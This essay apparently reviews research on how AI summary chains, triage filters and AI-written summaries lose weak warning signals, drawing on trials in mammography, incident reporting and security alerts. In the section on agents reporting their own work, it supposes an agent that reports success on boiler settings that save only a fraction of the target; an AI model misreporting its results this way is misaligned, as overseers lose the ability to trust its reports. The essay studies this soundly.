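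The percentages may overstate the remedy's benefit, because Liu chose the games where the chain had done worst compared with memory. Some of those results were probably bad luck and would have improved in any rerun. Across all 56 games, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61 percent. The 95 percent interval for that gain ran from 0.15 to 0.64 marks, so the benefit looks real but its size is uncertain.

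### How a pattern disappears

Suppose the boiler leaks fumes only when the wind is from the east and the laundry dryers are running. In the first week, the technician records fumes, an east wind, a broken light and the noise of the dryers. The AI system that writes the weekly note has no evidence that the dryers matter, so it writes "fumes on Tuesday, windy."

In the fifth week the fumes return. The system now has the running note and the new record, which mentions the dryers, as the first record did. Because the running note left them out, the system has no way to connect the dryers to both incidents. It writes "fumes twice, weather-related," and the next note builds on that. Each note fairly summarizes the information its writer had, but none includes the cause, which a writer with both records could have found. NASA's database obscured the foam trend in a similar way.

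Liu checked the notes against a list of each game's rules, and the results fit this explanation. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89 percent of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note included it 14 percent of the time. Wrong rules were rare, but the next writer repeated them 60 percent of the time and corrected them 16 percent of the time, even though it had just played the game. On the hard games, notes written from the full record contained about twice as many of the rules.

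Instructions to write better notes hardly helped. Liu asked for revisions of the inherited note, and for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but with notes limited to 300 characters, neither helped nearly as much as access to the records. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score of GPT-6.1 Sol's chain from 1.65 to 3.83 marks, probably because the notes had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. Where a company can't keep or reread the original records, longer running summaries are the next best option.

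The chain lost almost nothing on games that a model worked out within two lives, and there was little to lose on games it could never work out. The losses were largest on games between these extremes, so a stronger model moves the losses to harder games rather than eliminating them. For a company, the equivalent would be hazards that take several incidents to understand.

People may be better at this. Liu's design follows an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of people left one another messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players had two lives each, and they could pass on a route through the game, which wouldn't help in Liu's games because the layouts change. Liu's experiment shows that running summaries lose patterns. Nobody has yet reported how people do on the same games, so it can't show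 that a building manager who updated the same note every week would lose fewer.

### Going back to the source

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when later stages can't see the original document. They split the work of solving each mathematics problem among several AI stages, the first of which usually listed the quantities and the question. In one version each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also saw the original problem. With four stages, Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 percent of one set of problems without the original and 55.5 percent with it. It solved 79.5 percent in a single step.

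On the same problems, 17 of 20 models did measurably worse when the later stages couldn't see the original. Giving those stages a copy with the same layout but the words blanked out didn't help, so they needed the content and not just a longer prompt. Even Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that solved 86.5 percent of the problems alone, lost 37 points.

In a three-stage version, Gemma 3 lost 36.5 points when the first stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked." The loss fell to 7 points when Bu and colleagues also had it list "every relationship stated between them." At the housing company, the equivalent of the first instruction would be a list that includes soot, headaches and two replaced alarms but doesn't show that they all came from the same building.

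This seems to contradict Liu, who found that instructions barely helped. The results probably differ because the mathematics problems stated the relationships, so a stage told to keep them could copy them, whereas in Liu's games nobody had stated the rule yet. An instruction can preserve what is already in the text, but a writer needs the earlier records to find what nobody has noticed.

If only one stage can see the original again, it should be a stage after the one that loses information. Bu and colleagues tested this in chains with a single step that dropped information. For Gemma 3, showing the problem to the stage after that step recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that full access would have recovered. Showing it to the stage before that step made the result slightly worse. A company would do better to connect the system that writes the director's page to the technicians' records than to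 buy the technicians a better writing assistant. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and the tests used mathematics problems, where it is clear what to look for.

Ao and colleagues found that a second review helps little if it relies on the same reports. An AI planner assigned service providers to appointments and got five of eight cases right. A reviewer that reread the planner's reports also got five right. Another reviewer, which could request the original records, got all eight right after opening an average of 2.25 of them. Eight cases is a very small sample, but they calculated that the first reviewer had already made the best decisions its information allowed. A more capable reviewer with the same reports could not have expected to do better, as the data processing inequality implies.

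They also prove that the report which answers the most questions immediately can be a very poor starting point for investigation. In their example, applied to the housing company, a report has room for ten yes-or-no answers. The writer can use them to record whether each of ten routine items is in order, or to identify which of 1,024 valves is leaking, since ten such answers distinguish 2¹⁰ possibilities. If the director asks about the leak less often than about any single routine item, the routine report answers more of his questions immediately. But when he does ask about the leak, someone may have to check 1,023 valves. With the report that identifies the valve, no question takes more than one check. A company that judges AI summaries by how rarely anyone needs to follow them up would choose the routine report.

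### Which information survives

One possible explanation for the differences between these experiments is that stated facts survive when strong models copy them, while inferences, tone and unfinished understanding disappear when models transform a text. Zeng's relays and the difference between Fernandez's Collector and Evaluator fit this explanation, but other results fit it less well.

Two-thirds of the 26 pieces of information in the library article disappeared once the systems had to choose what was important, even though the article had stated all of them plainly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 rounds of edits. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the document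 marked them. Long documents and irrelevant files made the corruption worse. Zeng's briefings were short and contained only twelve facts, so his near-perfect results may not extend to a long inspection file that several systems keep updating.

Inferences, however, can survive very well. Liu's chains kept correct conclusions from one note to the next far more reliably than they reached new ones. This is uncertainty absorption again, since a conclusion like "weather-related" is easy to pass on even when the evidence for it is gone.

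The experiments suggest that a capable model preserves information fairly reliably when it only has to repeat a short message. When it has to choose what to pass on, the result depends on whether it recognizes what matters. Weak signals are therefore more likely to be lost, since they are by definition hard to recognize.

Even this rule goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiments differ in their models, texts, number of steps and scoring methods. No experiment seems to have run the same reports through the same strong model in two chains, one told to copy and the other to summarize, and counted the warnings that survived. The telephone game in *The PIMMUR Principles* comes close, but it measured the overall similarity of the texts, which can stay high when information is lost. In *Lost Before Translation*, a measure of this kind was still about 0.78 out of 1 after two-thirds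 of the marked information had disappeared.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent may misunderstand the work it has just done, so its report can mislead without passing through a long chain. Liu's players wrote about games they had just played. In GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes on ten games with large losses, 16 percent of the content was true rules, 18 percent was false claims and 65 percent described a single game. In its notes on ten games without losses, 44 percent was true rules and 8 percent was false claims. Some of the false claims probably came from inherited notes, so these figures don't show how often an agent misreports its own work.

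An agent could also exaggerate its results. Suppose the housing company asks an agent to find boiler settings that save as much gas as an engineer's plan, which the agent has not seen. The agent runs trials for a day, finds settings that save a small fraction of what the engineer's plan saves, and reports success.

A manager who receives only the agent's write-up cannot compare it with the real saving, as someone who had read the gas meters could. This is true whether the agent misjudged its trials or favored good news. If the write-up becomes the first message in a relay, everyone above the manager will receive the exaggeration even if the message is copied perfectly.

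## Trials of AI that sorts cases and alarms

A triage system can cause a warning to be missed by placing it too far down a queue, even if the wording is unchanged. AI sorting had good results in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 people. But that trial concerned breast cancer, where missed cases usually come to light within a few years, while missed warnings inside an organization are often never discovered.

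### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most triage software scores each case by how urgent or suspicious it looks. The organization sets a threshold, and cases above it go to a person. The software may put the others in a slower queue, send them for a quicker check, or close them.

At a given threshold, a filter's sensitivity is the share of genuine cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both can look excellent even when nearly every flag is wrong. Suppose an organization receives 100,000 reports, of which 10 contain a genuine warning. A filter with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-alarm rate passes on 9 of the 10 warnings, along with about 1,000 harmless reports. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged reports contains a genuine warning.

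At ten minutes each, checking them takes one person about four weeks. The staff soon notice that the flags are almost always wrong, so they raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the sensitivity to 60 percent. Only about 106 reports now need checking, and roughly one in 18 is genuine, but the filter misses four warnings instead of one. The three extra warnings it misses are the ones the software rated least alarming, so they are likely to be weak signals, and they are hidden without anyone intending it.

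In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between missed severe reports and false alarms on 115 real reports of radiotherapy incidents, 39 of them severe. When their model flagged 20 percent of the reports, it caught 18 of the severe ones and raised 5 false alarms. When it flagged 50 percent, it caught 31 and raised 27 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable where a third of reports are severe. But if only 10 in 100,000 reports were genuine warnings, a model with the same error rates as the 50 percent setting would catch about 8 of them and raise about 35,500 false alarms.

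### The Swedish mammography trial

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each examination for cancer risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The radiologists could use the AI's findings when reading the images.

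Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. In an earlier analysis, described in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

Doctors also counted interval cancers, which were not detected at screening but were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12 percent fewer with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, since the results were compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more, as the researchers had designed it to do.

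This is strong evidence that AI can direct human attention well, but weaker evidence for software that closes cases by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from pointing out suspicious areas.

An older Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, gives some idea of how many cancers screening would miss if nobody read the cases below an AI filter's threshold. In a sample that deliberately included many cancers, an AI system gave 22 percent of examinations its lowest score, and these included 26 of the 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had detected only 3 of the 26 at screening, and the other 23 surfaced later. A screening program that discarded those examinations unread would therefore have missed only 3 cancers that radiologists had caught.

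AI can also add cases for people to review without removing any. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination as usual and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. Triple reading did better than conventional reading. A filter used this way can't hide a case that people would have flagged, though it can waste their time.

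### Why doctors could count the misses

The mammography researchers knew they were looking for cancer, and doctors had an established way to diagnose it. A radiologist read every examination, so a low AI score never settled a case. Follow-up then revealed cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. Without follow-up, the researchers would not have known that ordinary double reading missed about a quarter of cancers.

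The housing company has few of these advantages. "Anything worrying" isn't a defined target, and two managers might disagree about whether a note qualifies. If the filter hides the note about fumes and the wind then changes, nobody finds out that the filter made a mistake. The mistake could also go unnoticed if a tenant gets headaches, because a doctor may blame a virus.

The company could have people read a random sample of the reports that the filter dismissed, but this works badly when warnings are rare. In the example of 100,000 reports, the first filter dismisses about 99,000, including one genuine warning. Someone who reads 1,000 of those has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Even if the filter had dismissed all ten genuine warnings, the chance of finding at least one would be only about 10 percent. An audit that finds no missed warnings is therefore almost no evidence that the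 filter works. The company could measure the filter's sensitivity much faster by planting test warnings among the reports, but only for the kinds of danger that the testers had thought of.

### Incident reports

Hospitals, airlines and manufacturers collect staff reports of errors and near misses, usually more than their safety specialists can study. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of software that sorts these reports, because a filter that dismissed all 100,000 reports in the example would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

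*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini could decide if Swedish incident reports involved a medication error. The model agreed with two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports. By the pharmacists' standard, five of the eight disagreements were false alarms and three were missed errors. This is an impressive result for a small model that newer ones have overtaken. But medication errors are a familiar category, and the study measured agreement with the pharmacists, not how well the model catches unusual cases.

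The system also produced six answers for each report, half of them from a prompt that criticized the first answer. Krifors and colleagues suggest that a person read any report on which the answers split four to two or three to three. This would catch some ambiguous reports, though not those on which the model makes the same mistake six times.

Language models can recognize rare categories when they have labeled examples to learn from. In *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025), researchers trained an older language model on 2,860 Australian reports to recognize ten types of incident. It scored above 89 percent on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and it handled rare types, such as mistakes when one team hands a patient to another, better than a simpler network did. This is good evidence that language models don't inevitably overlook uncommon incidents,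 although the test could not include types that nobody had yet named.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on whether a hospital must report an event under Minnesota's list of 29 serious events. The cases were synthetic, but two patient-safety experts agreed with nearly all of the benchmark's answers in a sample of 90. GPT-5.5 was right in 97.8 percent of cases where the facts were complete and the policy was clear. When the policy did not address the case or contradicted itself, and the right answer was "uncertain," GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 66.5 percent, and the older GPT-5's was 7.8 percent.

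In nearly all of its mistakes on these ambiguous cases, GPT-5.5 called an event reportable when it was not. Han and colleagues worry that such errors would overwhelm safety managers, and the base-rate arithmetic supports this concern. Still, a person sees the events that the model reports unnecessarily. The greater danger is an event unlike anything on the list, because even a perfectly accurate model would class it as not reportable.

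The nearest evidence on emergency patients comes from *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study in which models and physicians wrote ward-round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning. The average potential for harm was low, but 8 of DeepSeek's records and 5 of ChatGPT's contained errors that could do serious harm, compared with 2 of the physicians'. Some of these errors assigned critically ill patients a lower level of nursing care, which is a triage mistake. The numbers are small, and the study did not test sorting patients on arrival.

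A triage system is also limited by what people know when a report comes in. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which part of a cockpit display a repair shop would replace, using 5,792 repairs at GE Aerospace. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts each category equally, the models scored 0.33 when given the customer's first report, 0.78 with the technician's diagnosis and 0.91 with the description of the finished repair. None of the model changes the researchers tried made a difference of more than 0.1.

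Their models were much simpler than current ones, but current models can't use a diagnosis that nobody has written yet either. If the housing company tests its filter on completed case files, it will overestimate how well the filter handles a tenant's first e-mail about a headache.

### Security alerts

Computer security teams face the base-rate problem every day, because nearly all the alerts they receive are harmless. Human analysts miss some threats too. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts catch about 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms.

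In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways for a language model to investigate alerts. They used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them caused by the attack. The model could search the surrounding computer records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or send it to a person. The five approaches missed 40.4 to 70.2 percent of the attack alerts.

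One reason was that the model treated an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. When its searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. The housing company's system might make the same mistake if it searched for "carbon monoxide" and found nothing because the technician had written "spillage." Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse in one approach, correcting 16 wrong decisions but changing 79 right ones to wrong.

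Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. The system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people. The improvement is large, and requiring stronger evidence for dismissal makes sense for any triage layer.

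The test was easier than it looks, however. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Forwarding every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, fewer than the new system missed, and raised no false alarms. The model did not have this information, so the failures of the first five approaches are still informative. But only two alerts came from the stage where the attacker gained greater control of a machine, which is too few to measure sensitivity to that stage.

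*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closer to testing for new dangers. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems and 26 types of attack, and judged each detection method by how many attacks it found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. A set of simple rules found 73 percent of attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1 percent when limited to 100 a day.

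A language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it reviewed, but also 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. The results improved when a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and the model could close only some of the others. The complete system found 61 percent of attacks, with about six false alarms a day. It found 17 percent of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it.

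That last figure is the most relevant to weak signals, and it is much lower than the others. It comes from a simulation, and Canale did not test how human analysts would have done on the same attacks. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within the limit halved. A growing organization can thus miss more warnings even if its software and staff work as before.

### Searching everyone's records

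AI can also read every unit's reports, rather than filter them, and look for a pattern that no single unit could see. The ten offices in the boiler example, working separately, could not pool their evidence this way.

Canale's simulation provides a test with known outcomes. Many of the attacks left faint traces in several systems, none of them conclusive alone. The software found 62 percent of these attacks at first, and 81 percent when it rated a person, device or service as more suspicious for being connected to a suspicious one. The signals and the limit on false alarms were the same in both cases. The gain came from ordinary calculation over a network of connections and did not require a language model.

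The simulation favored this method because every system kept complete logs and the software could tell which records concerned the same person. Real organizations seldom have records that are so complete and easy to link. On a set of real login records from a single source, Canale's methods found the attackers within the limit only once.

Language models may not combine separate warning signs unless asked to. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), five models were nearly perfect at detecting when one sensor had passed its safety limit. They gave few or no warnings when several readings were high but each was below its limit. The test included only 20 such scenarios, and no safety experts had confirmed that they called for a warning. One suggested remedy is to have software add up the readings by a fixed formula.

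Organizations are already trying this kind of search on safety reports. According to Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025), Stanford Medicine Children's Health uses ChatGPT to find trends in weekly near-miss reports that run to 30 pages. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* describes similar work in shipping. AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) describes how several Swedish regions are collaborating on the data sharing that a wider search would need.

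These uses are sensible because often nobody would otherwise read the reports together. But a trend that staff find useful may not be a real hazard. Wang and Wang (2026) also point out, in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, that a study of 9,357 safety reports in which a language model agreed well with people assessed readiness for use, not what happened in use. A convincing test would run the search on records from before an accident and check whether it found the hazard without also flagging dozens of harmless trends.

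False patterns are a serious risk because a thorough search makes many comparisons. Suppose a program checks 10,000 combinations of building, fault and weather, and each has a 1 percent chance of looking suspicious by coincidence. The program will find about 100 false patterns, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for each. Checking the patterns against another year's records would remove all but about one, but it would also discard a genuine warning that had occurred only once.

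The search also can't find what nobody wrote down. Krifors and colleagues cite research showing that hospital reporting systems capture only about 1 percent of medication errors. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* argues that experts often sense trouble in ways that never enter formal records.

### Filters that inherit old judgments

Developers often train a filter on cases that people have already sorted. *CORTEX* (2025), for instance, describes security software that imitates analysts by closing the kinds of alert they used to close. This saves a lot of work when the analysts were right.

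If NASA had trained a filter on its own records before 1986, the filter would have learned that O-ring erosion was acceptable. A filter trained before 2003 would have learned to send foam strikes to the maintenance department. Either filter would have scored very well when tested on more of NASA's records, because the test would have counted the engineers' earlier judgments as the right answers.

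Canale found a similar effect in software. Security teams commonly silence rules that have gone off during harmless activity, and Canale's tuned system did this automatically. Tuning reduced false alarms but also cut the system's sensitivity to new types of attack by two-thirds.

Further training can strengthen the bias toward dismissal. Canale took a small language model that had already learned from labeled alerts and trained it again, rewarding correct verdicts. Before this second round, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Across six training runs, that rate rose to between 43 and 86 percent.

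Past labels may not express a consistent judgment. More than 500 people had classified the 75,000 Swedish reports that Krifors and colleagues started with. When the model learned from examples of those classifications, it agreed with the manual labels only about half the time. The researchers did better by writing down the rules of thumb that experienced pharmacists used. Written rules let people see and dispute the pharmacists' judgment, but the filter still depends on it.

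Beidler and colleagues cite a study in which 28 radiotherapy employees rated the severity of incidents, with agreement of 0.376 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on one hospital's ratings did little better than chance on reports from an international database, apparently because it had learned that hospital's idea of severity. It improved greatly after more training on the database's ratings. On a set of 59 reports, individual employees matched a committee's ratings no better than the models did, so having one employee filter the reports instead would not have solved the problem.

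How much a high score means also depends on who assigned the labels. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from people in aviation, and the analyst who writes a report's synopsis also labels its main problem. Ihshaish and colleagues found that more advanced models predicted this label slightly better from the synopsis than from the reporter's account. A filter trained on such data may be learning what the analyst noticed.

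One remedy is to use labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion at the time. At GE Aerospace, the label was the part that the shop replaced. In the mammography trial, a cancer counted even if everyone who read the images had called them normal. This works when outcomes arrive soon and often. With the Challenger O-rings, the first unmistakable outcome was the accident that killed seven people.

A general language model can instead work from a written policy, as in Han and colleagues' test, without learning from past cases. But the policy also reflects what people once considered important, and the models did worst where it gave no clear answer. A company that cannot test its filter on new hazards could at least use it to add cases to those that people already examine, as ScreenTrustCAD did with its third reader, but this would not save staff time, the usual reason for buying a filter.

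## Experiments on people who decide from AI summaries

A warning missing from a summary does no harm if the reader notices the gap or opens the original document. Experiments give some evidence of how often readers do either. Doctors make good subjects because researchers can check their answers against a patient's record. Other experiments have used shoppers and people reading search results.

### Doctors with a question to answer

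In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about the heart failure history of each of eight patients. For some patients the physicians had only the hospital record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the underlying notes. They got 86.7 percent of the answers right with the summary and 88.1 percent without it, and took 9.5 minutes with it and 10.3 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 30 completed questionnaires in each condition, the study could easily have missed a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points.

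The physicians answered 69.5 percent of the questions from the summary alone, including 82.7 percent of those about past heart procedures but only 27.6 percent of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Perhaps the summaries often lacked that information, or perhaps the physicians didn't trust them on something that could hurt the patient. Either way, the physicians had a specific question, so they could tell when the summary hadn't settled it.

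The housing company's director has no such question in mind when he reads "Boiler serviced, monitoring." Verma and colleagues also built their summaries from a template of facts that matter in heart failure, then asked doctors about heart failure. The experiment is good evidence that doctors can safely use a summary to look up things they know they need, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice that a summary had left out an early sign of another disease.

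### False statements and missing facts

*OmitEHR* (2026) and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* argue that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because an omission leaves nothing on the page for a reader to doubt and look up. An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) gives this plausible argument little support.

Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Ninety percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports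 that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

Four flawed drafts are too few to settle the matter, and they were replies to patients, not summaries. The physicians also worked without the source document. Without it, false statements are also hard to catch, because readers have to notice a conflict with something they already know. Having the source should help more with false statements than with omissions, since checking a statement takes a single lookup, while finding an omission can mean reading the whole document.

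In the published experiments that Fox and colleagues collected, error detection rates ranged from about 25 to 92 percent. Rates were higher on easier tasks and also depended on whether the reader had the source. In a study that *OmitEHR* cites, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. So clinicians can find omissions, but these counts don't show how many they missed.

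A pilot covering 100 admissions at the NYU Langone hospital system suggests that polished writing makes readers less careful. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors who then reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions, which makes it less likely that the junior doctors edited fewer of them because the AI wrote well. The senior doctors' findings also show that a second reader can catch some of the errors the first one missed.

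A company might prefer to have a second AI system do the checking. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of medical notes, each made up of a clean note and one with a single planted flaw. They asked an AI judge, set up in eight different ways, to compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one 79 to 94 percent of the time. When the flaw was an omission, it did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance.

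Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers did not make the judge useful. It improved when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the clean ones, while another caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially and designed the first version themselves, so they have an interest in good results, but the results they report are modest.

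*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary omitted a fact by replacing that fact in the source, such as "soot near the flue," with a plausible alternative and measuring whether the existing summary becomes less probable. If the replacement makes no difference, the summary probably never used the fact. In tests on one small, old model, the method scored 0.825 at telling included facts from omitted ones, where chance is 0.5. The best method that used only the texts scored 0.640.

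Like Verma's physicians, these programs do better when given something specific to look for. The housing company could therefore require every summary to answer a fixed list of questions about gas, fire, water and structural damage, with "not reported" as a permitted answer. The director would then see when information was missing, at least for the hazards on the list.

### How a summary changes the reader's opinion

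A summary can also include the bad news and still leave the reader with the wrong impression, as the Columbia slide did. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) studied this with product reviews and news interviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the part that involved people. Seventy participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews.

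That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which the university's announcement reports as "32% more likely." It is also close to a worst case, because the researchers picked summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the four models tested turned a negative Amazon review into a positive summary only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the time. They turned positive reviews into neutral summaries much more often, which would presumably discourage buyers.

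For warnings, the more relevant change is from negative to neutral, which softens bad news. This happened in 8.9 to 13.1 percent of the news interview summaries, somewhat more often than the change from neutral to negative (7.3 to 8.6 percent). The models were small or old even in 2025, and another model did the labeling.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether reading the source corrects a summary's influence. They showed 278 American adults the product pages for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants then read an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries by hand to create a positive and a negative summary of each product with the same structure.

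On average, reading the summary moved opinions 0.64 points toward it on a five-point scale. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. A negative summary shown before the reviews lowered opinions by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3, according to estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Product pages are advertisements, so opinions may already have been too high to rise much.

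This is fairly reassuring about warnings that survive summarization, since readers do notice when a summary includes one. It is less reassuring about warnings that are lost. If the director already assumes that his boilers are safe, he can go on believing it without being persuaded by a summary that omits the warning.

When the reviews and the summary disagreed, reading the reviews changed people's opinion of the product about 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for reading the summary. The summary had much less influence when it came after the reviews than when it came before them. But Wang and colleagues showed every participant both texts, and they cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in their Google results are less likely to click on the links.

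Summaries of public debates have similar effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four disputed topics, with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved toward the summary's position. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues (2026) in which AI summaries led people to see polarized social media threads as balanced. Displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority, so counting opinions to make a summary fairer has a drawback. A percentage would make a lone technician who disagrees with forty colleagues look even less credible.

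Wording also has an effect. Belem and colleagues cite findings that people change their beliefs more when an AI system sounds confident (Wu et al., 2025; Guingrich et al., 2026) and that confident answers are linked to excessive reliance on AI (Steyvers et al., 2025). So if a summary changes "the flue appears clear" to "the flue is clear," the director will probably be both misinformed and more convinced.

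### Links, warnings and confidence scores

Readers like links to the source. The physicians in Verma's study valued the references for checking, but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them. People who tried *JudgmentLens* (2026), a tool for reading long court judgments, also saw its links as a way to check an interpretation. One said that to understand the reasons for a ruling, "I would definitely return to the judgment." Another complained that a single link could open several passages, and that they then had to read them all.

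Readers can like links without using them, and Verma's physicians still relied on the summary alone for most questions. Links also lead only from a sentence in the summary to its source, so they make false statements easier to catch but don't lead the reader to source sentences that the summary left out.

Telling people to be skeptical may not help much either, because Wang's participants already were. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16 percent of cases, although it had changed their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the summary's influence, and that a notice about AI's unreliability would address a problem these readers didn't have. The comparison isn't quite fair to the participants, because a review that confirms an opinion can be helpful without changing it. The results are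 still a reason to doubt that a line saying "AI can make mistakes" would lead many directors to read the technician's page.

The evidence for confidence scores is better, at least for predictions. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust its housing estimates, and another in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance in predicting diabetes. A score can describe a prediction because a prediction is a single claim, but a summary that never mentions soot has no sentence about soot to mark as doubtful.

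Changing the order of the material looks more promising. The director can't read forty reports before he sees the summary, but the system could put the technician's own sentence about a hazard at the top, above the AI's account of the building. Wang's results suggest that the summary would then shape his first impression less. But the system would first have to identify that sentence as important.

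### When nobody would have read the source

Comparing a summary with a full reading can understate the summary's value, because busy people often don't finish the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read one simulated patient record. At that pace, a family doctor in Britain who read the whole record during a standard ten-minute appointment would have less than three minutes left for the patient.

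Suppose the housing director has ten minutes for forty reports, one of which contains a warning. Each report takes three minutes to read, so he has time for three. If he picks them at random and notices the warning 90 percent of the time when he reads the report containing it, his chance of finding it is about 7 percent. Now suppose he reads an AI summary that keeps such warnings only 40 percent of the time, and he notices 80 percent of those it keeps. His chance is 32 percent, even though the summary usually omits the warning. He would need about 43 minutes with the original reports to do as well. With two hours, he could read them all and have a 90 percent chance.

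A sensible director would start with the buildings that worry him rather than pick at random, which helps with known problems but not with a boiler that everyone thinks is fine. The arithmetic also assumes that the summary doesn't discourage him from reading reports he would otherwise have opened. If it does, the company gains least from the summary in the weeks when he has time to spare.

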